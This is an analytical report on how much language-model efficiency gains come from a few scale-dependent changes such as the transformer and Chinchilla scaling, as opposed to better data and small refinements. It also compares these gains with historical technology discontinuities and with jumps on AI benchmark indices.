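In an ablation of a language model, researchers replace one component with its older version and train the modified and original models on the same text. A difference of 0.05 in loss is hard to interpret, so they choose a loss that both models can reach and compare how much compute each needs to reach it. The ratio of these two amounts is the component's compute-equivalent gain.

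A comparison between an old and a new design is fair only if each model is trained with its own best settings. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the software adjusts the weights at each step. A rate that suits the new design may work badly for the old one, so using it for both can make the new design look better than it is.

A scaling experiment repeats the comparison at many model sizes. For each version of the method, researchers train models of different sizes, record the lowest loss at each amount of compute, and fit a scaling law to those points. The slopes of the fitted curves show whether the gain changes with compute, which a single ablation cannot show.

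### A 22,000-fold gain to explain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to results from more than 200 language models to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Over ten years, Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have made hardware only about 32 times more efficient.

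Nobody had a list of inventions that accounted for the 22,000-fold gain. An Epoch AI essay illustrates the puzzle with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart. If software improves tenfold a year, the essay's best guess for all training, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs look rather alike.

The estimate may be too high. The essay's writer, who worked on some of these studies, concedes that one of his models assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that correcting this assumption could reduce the growth rate to as little as one-ninth of the estimate.

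### Single changes and their combined effect

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing inventions by experiment. They began with ablations on a transformer of only 3.6 million weights:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Evening out the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's adjustments, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
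| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a unit in which one signal controls how much of another passes | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

None of these changes reached a factor of 2, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with a "retro" one that used old versions of four components. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9.

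They suggest that parts of a modern design suit one another, much as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Suppose a model needs 50 units of compute with two new parts, and 100 units with only one of them or neither. Removing either part from the finished model doubles the compute, so ablations attribute a factor of 2 to each part. Multiplying these gives a factor of 4, although the pair saved only a factor of 2. In this example, the first part added brings no benefit and the second brings the whole gain, but an ablation of the finished model cannot show this.

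Josephson reports a similar experiment by his team at the University of Chicago, on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. Three widely used improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5, which is modest even though the model was more than forty times larger than Gundlach's.

Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested. These were a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their many specialised sub-networks for each token. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

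### What the transformer changed

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-size list of numbers. To use a name that appeared 500 tokens ago, it must have kept that name in the summary through 500 updates. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token in the text, and its attention mechanism picks out the relevant ones directly.

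The transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time. The transformer therefore makes much better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. The figures below compare only FLOP, so they leave out one of the transformer's main practical benefits.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Models with these losses are poor, since a loss of 5.3 means giving the correct next token a typical probability of about one in 200, and 4.4 means about one in 80.

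The gap widens because the slopes differ. The modern transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067, so ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of the transformer's removable loss but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, so the refinements made since 2017 barely changed the slope, though they lowered the curve a little. Switching from LSTMs to transformers changed the slope much more.

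Extending the curves to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gives the transformer a gain of about 77-fold over the LSTM. Ho and colleagues had attributed a factor of 60 to this switch, and Josephson's team had estimated 20 to 50 at around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

### What Chinchilla corrected

The second large change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training text, and it required no new components. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of any extra compute into larger models. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text.

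In 2022 DeepMind concluded that when compute grows tenfold, a model's weights and training text should each grow about 3.2 times. To demonstrate this, it trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, using the same compute but four times as much text.

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute that Kaplan's rule wastes if DeepMind's scaling law is correct. It gives these values:

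| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.0 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.2 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.8 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 3.4 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 7.3 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 18 |

At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the two rules are equally good. At 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly would waste more than nine tenths of its compute. It is unclear how many developers followed the rule, so the table shows the correction's theoretical benefit, not what any company gained from it.

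Later studies traced Kaplan's error to several causes, including the small size of his models and his omission of the weights that represent tokens. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the correction took until 2022 because the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and because exposing it required many expensive runs. The first reason is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people find such errors fairly soon after they start to matter.

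Chinchilla is a small change by the definition used for the other cases, since a developer could adopt it by changing two numbers. The transformer is harder to classify because it replaced the core of the model but kept the next-token prediction task, the general training method and the kind of chip.

### From 29-fold to 3,360-fold

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla's correction adds a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together add a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold.

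The two large changes, the transformer and Chinchilla, are credited with 88 percent of the total gain of 3,360. Because gains multiply, this percentage is a share of the gain's logarithm. A 3,360-fold gain equals about 3.5 successive tenfold gains, and the two changes supply 3.1 of those. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate could explain the difference.

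The largest models in the experiments used roughly 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the extrapolation requires the curves to hold across another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the finding of scale dependence might itself depend on the scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in each direction. With the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When the loss was not held fixed, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The experiments are therefore compatible with the 22,000-fold estimate, but also with one 45 times smaller. The finding that two changes dominate is more robust than the total, because it held up in these tests.

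A poorly tuned baseline could also distort the slopes. One small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings that an influential 2017 study recommended, and 5.9 without dropout. On the fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement through scale would take about eight times the compute, which is roughly the entire gap between the LSTM and the transformer at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues used the better setting, but they acknowledge that other improvements may remain undiscovered. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs.

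The short training texts probably also put the transformer at a disadvantage. They were only 128 tokens long, so attention had little opportunity to use distant words. The gap might be larger with much longer texts, which would better reflect how people now use language models.

Published figures for this work differ because it has gone through several versions. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an earlier version. It gives the transformer's advantage at 2017 compute as 91 instead of 77, and the total as 21,400 instead of 3,360. The totals differ partly because the larger one runs to 2025. The earlier total also seemed to solve the whole puzzle, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reported it that way, but the latest version makes a more modest claim.

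### How the baseline sets the rate of progress

If a new method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare it with. Suppose everyone switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing more. If the transformer's advantage was tenfold at 2018 levels of compute and a hundredfold at 2025 levels, a comparison with LSTMs would show a further tenfold gain over those seven years, or about 39 percent a year. This would look like steady invention, although the further gain came only from using more compute with the same method.

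Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. Both figures are correct, but the LSTM comparison doesn't help a planner choose between this year's transformer and next year's.

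The rate of improvement also depends on how much compute the user has. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than hardware did. Forethought calculates from the earlier version that efficiency doubled every 7 months when compute rose as it did historically, but only every 13 months at a constant 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. An armed force that trains its own small models, for instance to classify sonar recordings, should therefore not expect them to improve as fast as the largest language models.

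### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect any benefit from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of the gains. His main example is Qwen3, a recent Chinese model whose architecture and training he considers practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. He attributes Qwen3's far better performance almost entirely to more text and to text that closely resembles benchmark tasks. He also cites AI companies' spending on human experts, with two suppliers of training data each earning around $1 billion a year.

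Millidge bases this judgement on experience, without detailed evidence, and calls it "theoretically just vibes". But he proposed a good way to test it, by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The earliest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit. The latest drew on the whole web and used a trained program to select the pages most likely to improve a model. They trained combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

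At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newer data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipe a gain of 3.7. Patel and Han consider the two effects mostly independent, because adding them explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. Here too, though, multiplying the separately measured compute gains would greatly exaggerate the total. Their product is 44, but changing both together produced a gain of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years.

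Which training data works better depends on the test. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older Reddit-based dataset. The benchmarks used ordinary English, so this is probably weak evidence of its value to a programmer or a patent lawyer. Patel and Han also adjusted few training settings other than the learning rate, and they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars.

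These findings conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than the headlines suggest. Patel and Han compared recipes from 2019 onward, when the transformer had already replaced the LSTM, and chose the best model size for each, which removes the benefit of Chinchilla's correction. Their experiment therefore excluded both large changes. The two studies also use different measures. The 22,000 estimate concerns text prediction, and training data rich in educational pages can raise test scores without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that loss is hard to translate into usefulness, so neither measure settles which change users would value more.

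It is uncertain whether the data gain would persist at larger scale. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little room for anything else. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering increasingly harmful as compute grows, until using all the data works best. In the experiments in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, however, up to ten passes through a strictly filtered collection could beat one pass through a collection ten times as large, at compute budgets spanning several orders of magnitude. This required changes to the training recipe, which may partly explain why the results differ.

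Neither side has tested the kinds of data that Millidge thinks matter most now, which are material written by experts and material generated by other models. Patel and Han studied collections of public web text. If expert-written and model-generated data are responsible for recent progress, the gains will be greatest on tasks for which somebody has paid to produce such data. Many military tasks appear in no commercial data set, and on those a new model may improve much less than its benchmark scores suggest.

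### Why small tests miss important changes

Josephson argues that perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain from better methods has come from changes whose benefits appear only at large scale. His team's experiments do not establish this, because the team tested a single small model and relied on earlier studies to judge what happens at scale. But Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way, and they raise the more troubling possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better.

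If the fitted curves are extended downwards, the transformer overtakes the LSTM at around 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, far less than any useful training run requires. A small experiment would have shown that the transformer was better, but greatly underestimated its advantage at larger scales. Chinchilla's correction was much easier to miss, since even a careful experiment at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP would have found no benefit.

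Even experiments that use thousands of times more compute than Gundlach and colleagues did can fail to show differences between designs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between architectures can almost vanish in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens when all are carefully tuned. The researchers therefore trained 64 models with up to 8 billion weights, tuned both the old and new designs, and compared them before any post-training could obscure the differences.

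In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that conclusions from small experiments about which data is better can flip. They object to the usual practice of training on every collection with identical settings because those settings may suit one collection better than another, even though the comparison looks fair.

Developers can reduce these risks by looking for a trend across model sizes instead of relying on a single result. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers test every proposed change to pre-training on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. At each size, they calculate the compute-equivalent gain over the old recipe. A gain that grows from one size to the next justifies further testing even if it starts small. They also limit the text available to the small models so that those models repeat it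 about as often as the final model will. Otherwise a small model would finish training before running out of a high-quality collection of text, and the test would overstate the collection's value.

Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, doubts that scale is such an obstacle, since researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He notes that methods have kept improving even though fewer developers now train models near the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of top chips, which few outsiders can match. Both seem right, in that organisations can discover scale-dependent changes before anyone trains the largest model, but mainly if they have a lot of compute. A defence ministry that relied on academic experiments for early warning could miss the most important changes, which may not show up at that scale.

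More compute also makes such changes easier to find. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times, so a researcher could hardly overlook it. Growth in compute therefore makes a long delay less likely, though it also makes a delayed jump larger.

### A few large steps or many small ones

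The experiments suggest that progress in text prediction came in a few large steps. Most of the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave gains of less than a factor of 1.5, and the two changes that mattered most came five years apart. The smooth historical trend is weak evidence against this, because if the benefit of one early change grew with compute, steadily rising compute would make it look like continuous improvement.

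Gundlach and colleagues may have left out some small improvements and underestimated others. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models gave a constant 2x gain, but Forethought cites two studies that put the gain at 7x and 20x, growing with compute. Gradual improvements to a known design could therefore have contributed much more than they estimated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Ten 1.2x gains would multiply to about 6x, although the ablations suggest that the real total would be lower.

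Some of this work also doesn't show up in measures of efficiency. Patel and Han think many changes to models were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which made those runs possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company whose chips do useful work 60 percent of the time. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40 percent until engineers restore it. The engineers have made the larger system 1.5 times more productive, but its measured efficiency is the same as before the company bought the extra chips.

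The same essay examines nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost in 2019. The essay suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for software that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 for better data. These factors are informed guesses, not measurements, but they show how a large total can build up without any dominant step. Nanochat and GPT-2 are both transformers, so the comparison excludes the largest step, the switch to that design.

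The evidence therefore supports both patterns. Rare changes altered how fast models improve with compute, and many modest gains in data, design and engineering came between them. If the rare changes account for most of the gains from better methods, those gains should slow whenever growth in compute slows. Epoch AI's essay argues against a strict version of this view, because capabilities kept rising in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. It considers better data the more likely explanation, but no public experiment has yet tested that at the scale of a leading model.

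## Long-run records: how often progress departs from its trend

Experiments on language models cover one technology over a few years, so they cannot show how unusual a large step is. Records of older technologies go back much further. AI Impacts collected 38 of them, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results, though it gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.

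### How AI Impacts chose and extended its trends

The group started from inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and offered a bounty for good suggestions. It then looked for measures with historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. At each new data point, it extended the earlier data as a straight line or an exponential curve, measured any discontinuity and judged whether it was clear enough to be convincing.

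Ten trends looked linear at some dates and exponential at others, and all ten contained a discontinuity. Among the 20 trends with a consistent shape, only about half contained one. Some of the measured discontinuities may therefore result from fitting the wrong curve to past progress.

Sixty-three events caused a discontinuity of ten years or more in at least one trend, and ten of these clearly brought more than a century's progress at once. The ten are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor. Grace expects the data to contain errors but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

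### Rare years and large shares of progress

On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a century-sized jump in any year. Yet these jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress, because one jump can contribute as much as centuries of ordinary improvement.

The yearly rate of discontinuities is very approximate. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only 0.02 percent, because a few records cover thousands of years with hardly any data. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, perhaps only because later records are better, and they have not obviously become more frequent since then.

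Even a low rate adds up across many technologies. At 0.1 percent a year, a planner who relies on one measure for ten years has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a jump of this size. With 50 independent measures, the chance of at least one jump is about 39 percent. These figures are upper limits, since AI Impacts looked for jumps where they seemed likely.

Discontinuities were far more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a discontinuity equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. Four overlapping measures of tall structures, with five to eight discontinuities each, exaggerate the contrast, but it still fits AI Impacts' economic argument that progress is smoothest in whatever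 people value most.

One military example is the Paris Gun, which could fire a shell about 25 miles into the air. AI Impacts counts this as a 227-year discontinuity in altitude. But the shell was small, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Germany wanted it to frighten Parisians, and a gun of this kind may have been possible for years before anyone thought it worth building.

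A new method can also replace an old one without a jump in performance. Among patients who took the treatment, penicillin does not seem to have been much more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, but it was much less unpleasant, so more people were willing to take it. A planner who watches only for jumps in performance would miss this kind of replacement.

### Nuclear explosives, flight and the intercontinental missile

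Over about a thousand years, the power of the best explosives per unit of weight doubled twice, from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a further eleven doublings. At the old rate, those eleven doublings would have taken more than 5,000 years, and AI Impacts' fit gives about 7,000.

Chemical explosives draw on the energy of the bonds between atoms, and nuclear weapons on the far greater energy inside the nucleus, so the old trend contained no information about the new one. Grace lists other possible reasons for the size of the jump. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists recognised that nuclear weapons were possible, they were already worth pursuing on a huge scale. A chain reaction also needs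 a critical mass of material, which made it hard to build a much weaker bomb first.

The survey measures jumps regardless of cause, so it doesn't show what share came from small changes. The Manhattan Project was certainly not a small change, but the superconductor discovery comes closer. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance up to about 30 kelvin, roughly the limit that the accepted theory seemed to allow. A year later, another compound from the same family did so above 90 kelvin, a 140-year discontinuity.

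Transatlantic flight is a simple case of a range threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft became faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record. In 1919 Alcock and Brown crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a discontinuity of 351 years.

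The threshold made a large jump unavoidable for missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can travel far only if it is moving very fast when it starts to coast. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, and the previous entry in AI Impacts' record, a 1945 airliner, flew at 288 knots. Any missile with enough range therefore had to be at least about 24 times as fast as the airliner. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, reached about 10,000 knots.

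AI Impacts puts the R-7 missile about 500 years ahead of the trend, not much further than Alcock and Brown's flight, although the missile multiplied the record speed by 35 and the flight multiplied it by only 4. Aeroplanes had made the trend steeper by the time of the R-7, so a jump of a given size equalled fewer years of progress.

Grace argues that a careful observer could have predicted the missile jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and physics determines how fast a rocket must go to cross an ocean. An observer who looked only at the record of Atlantic crossings would have had no warning.

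### Jumps and the growth that follows

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it in 1956, and by 129 miles per hour a year afterwards. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

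The link between discontinuities and faster progress comes partly from how discontinuities are measured. If progress speeds up between two readings, the second reading lies above the old trend and may count as a discontinuity, even if there was no sudden jump. The link is still useful to planners, who need to know about faster progress however it began.

There are also exceptions. The Pyramid of Djoser began about a century of rapid growth, in which five successive pyramids raised the height record from 13 to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship ever built for about 40 years, perhaps because it never carried enough cargo or passengers to cover its costs.

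### Image recognition and chess

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contained a discontinuity of ten years. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in ImageNet error rates, but that comparison relies on two years of contest results, which are barely enough to establish a trend.

The chess record is much longer. AI Impacts used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating of the best program in each year from 1984 to 2018. These ratings rose so smoothly that the one for 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out. The data end before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, and the survey does not include Go, where Christiano estimated that AlphaGo's successor was about ten years ahead of the trend. As Grace says, two trends are too few to establish whether AI resembles other technologies.

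### Unusually large steps on AI benchmarks

Another way to measure a jump is to compare it with the usual size of an improvement instead of counting years. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) did this in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* for 1,552 record improvements on 435 AI benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. They borrowed the approach from speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Speedruns have much longer series of records than AI benchmarks, and successive improvements tend to shrink in a regular pattern.

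For AI benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla convert the error rate R into log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). On this scale, cutting errors from 2 to 1 percent counts for as much as cutting them from 20 to 11 percent. The size of the t-th improvement on a benchmark then follows

ln(size) = α + β × ln(t) + ε

where α sets the typical size of the first improvement, β sets how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is random scatter. With the fitted averages of −1.5 for α and −0.57 for β, a typical first improvement takes an error rate from 20 to about 17 percent. The eighth improvement is typically about 30 percent as large as the first.

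The scatter, which determines how often jumps occur, roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 2 percent of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations above the middle, and about 2 percent of the model's actual errors were this large. Two units on this logarithmic scale are a factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or 7.4, so about one improvement in 50 should be at least 7.4 times the typical size. In the example, an improvement 7.4 times the typical size would cut the error rate from 20 percent to 5 percent, rather than to 17 percent.

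Erdil and Sevilla conclude that improvements more than ten times the usual size happen "once every fifty times at most". Their curve gives a lower rate for a tenfold step, between about one in 60 and one in 95, depending on how one rounds the standard deviation.

The one-in-50 rate is per improvement, not per year. If improvements are independent, a benchmark that goes through eight of them has about a 15 percent chance of at least one step 7.4 times the typical size. The 1,552 improvements in the data should include about 30 such steps. If a benchmark's record improves every six months, a step of this size brings nearly four years' progress at once. That could easily overturn a buyer's plans, even though it would not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

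These estimates have two main weaknesses. No benchmark in the data had more than 13 improvements, so the estimated rate of rare events depends on pooling very different tests and on the assumed shape of the scatter around the trend. Erdil and Sevilla also model each large step as a one-off and leave lasting changes of pace to later work. Reasoning training, which arrived three years after their data end, seems to have produced both a large step and a lasting change of pace.

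### A jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks soon become too easy to register further progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining dozens of them, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

S(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Software then finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the known scores. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, it can also compare two models that have no test in common. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

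The arrival of reasoning models looks like a jump on this index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. Scores rose 4.2 points in the first 15 months and 12.3 points in the next six. At the earlier rate of 0.28 points a month, the second gain would have taken about 44 months, so o1 was about 38 months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, and a later edition gives gains of 3.8 and 12.7 points, which put o1 about 44 months ahead.

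The result depends far more on where the earlier trend begins:

| First model in the trend | Gain by June 2024 | Time the next 12.3 points would have taken | o1's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4.2 points in 15 months | 44 months | 38 months |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 11.4 points in 27 months | 29 months | 23 months |
| GLaM (Google), December 2021 | 21.0 points in 30 months | 18 months | 12 months |

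Starting the trend 15 months earlier cuts the lead from more than three years to one. The short baseline is misleading because it starts with GPT-4, which was well ahead of its rivals. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, so the trend begins with a plateau. The long baseline is less reliable in another way, because few of the benchmarks have results for the oldest models. Even GPT-4's score is uncertain. Its error range in the earlier edition runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so there may have been no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

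The longer baseline seems more reasonable, because a planner would have had no reason to ignore the years before GPT-4. Ho and colleagues reach a similar result. A straight line through the best models up to September 2024, extended forward, would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

However large the jump was, The Decoder reports that o1 led the index for only a little over three months. That was still the second-longest lead, after GPT-4's, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

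### Faster growth since April 2024

To find out when progress sped up, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90 percent range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. In 2,000 tests on randomly resampled data, the bent line fit better than a single straight one 80 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, so the acceleration may have been more gradual than the bend suggests.

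April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models, so reasoning training is a doubtful explanation. The online discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem with the record kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and measures the length of software task they can complete. According to the discussion, METR's faster trend began in February or March 2024 and includes several models without reasoning training. Epoch AI, however, dates the break in METR's record to October 2024.

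The early date may be a side effect of the fitting method. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden step, so the best fit starts the steeper line before the step happens. In Epoch AI's later comparison, separate lines, which allow a step, fitted best. But there are also signs of another cause. In the later edition of the index, the best models without reasoning training gained 3.8 points in the 15 months to June 2024 and 7.6 in the following eight months. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning in general at that time, and better data could have helped models both with and without reasoning training.

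Real-time detection of such a change is unreliable. Ho and colleagues created artificial data in which the growth rate doubled, and their method usually detected the doubling within two or three months. On artificial data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. A planner who used the method as an alarm would need other evidence before acting.

AI progress may have accelerated again in late 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, a November 2026 METR report found that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since then, on Anthropic's own version of the index. Including other developers' models reduces the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4. A single jump fits these data about as well as a lasting change of pace.

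### Single tasks and the average of many

Progress on a single benchmark can be far more abrupt than progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, the best language models solved 3 percent in May 2025, and Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4 percent in July 2026. Over the same 14 months, the best score on the index rose from about 147 to 162, close to its usual pace.

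The S-shaped curve explains part of the difference. If a model's capability rose at a steady rate and its score went from 3 to 90.4 percent in 14 months, the score would be only 14 percent after four months but 65 percent after ten. More than half of the gain would fall in the six months between those two points. The rise on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore not proof of a new method, although new methods and training aimed at such puzzles may well have contributed.

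An average across many tests can rise steadily even when progress on each test is abrupt. If the best score on each of 40 tests jumps once, from 20 to 60 percent, and one jump comes each month, the average rises by exactly one point a month for 40 months. Someone who needs only the skill measured by one of these tests sees 39 months without progress and one month with a gain of 40 points.

The average stays smooth only if the benchmarks jump at different times. Reasoning training improved most of them within a few months of each other, so the index jumped too.

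Grace also doubts that narrow jumps always disappear in a broader measure. Rocket altitudes may rise steadily and still bend the overall altitude record sharply when rockets overtake everything else. This can happen because a record counts only the best result, while an average counts them all. The Epoch Capabilities Index averages across tests, but its trend follows only the best model at each date, so a single model that is better at most things can still make the trend jump.

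The size of the advance made by the first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, depended on what the user needed to send. For a message of 140 characters, the telegraph was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend, because a ship took more than a week. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so anything longer than about 1,400 words still travelled faster by sea. A broad measure of telecommunications, which multiplies the rate of transmission by the distance, rose without a discontinuity from 1840 to 2015.

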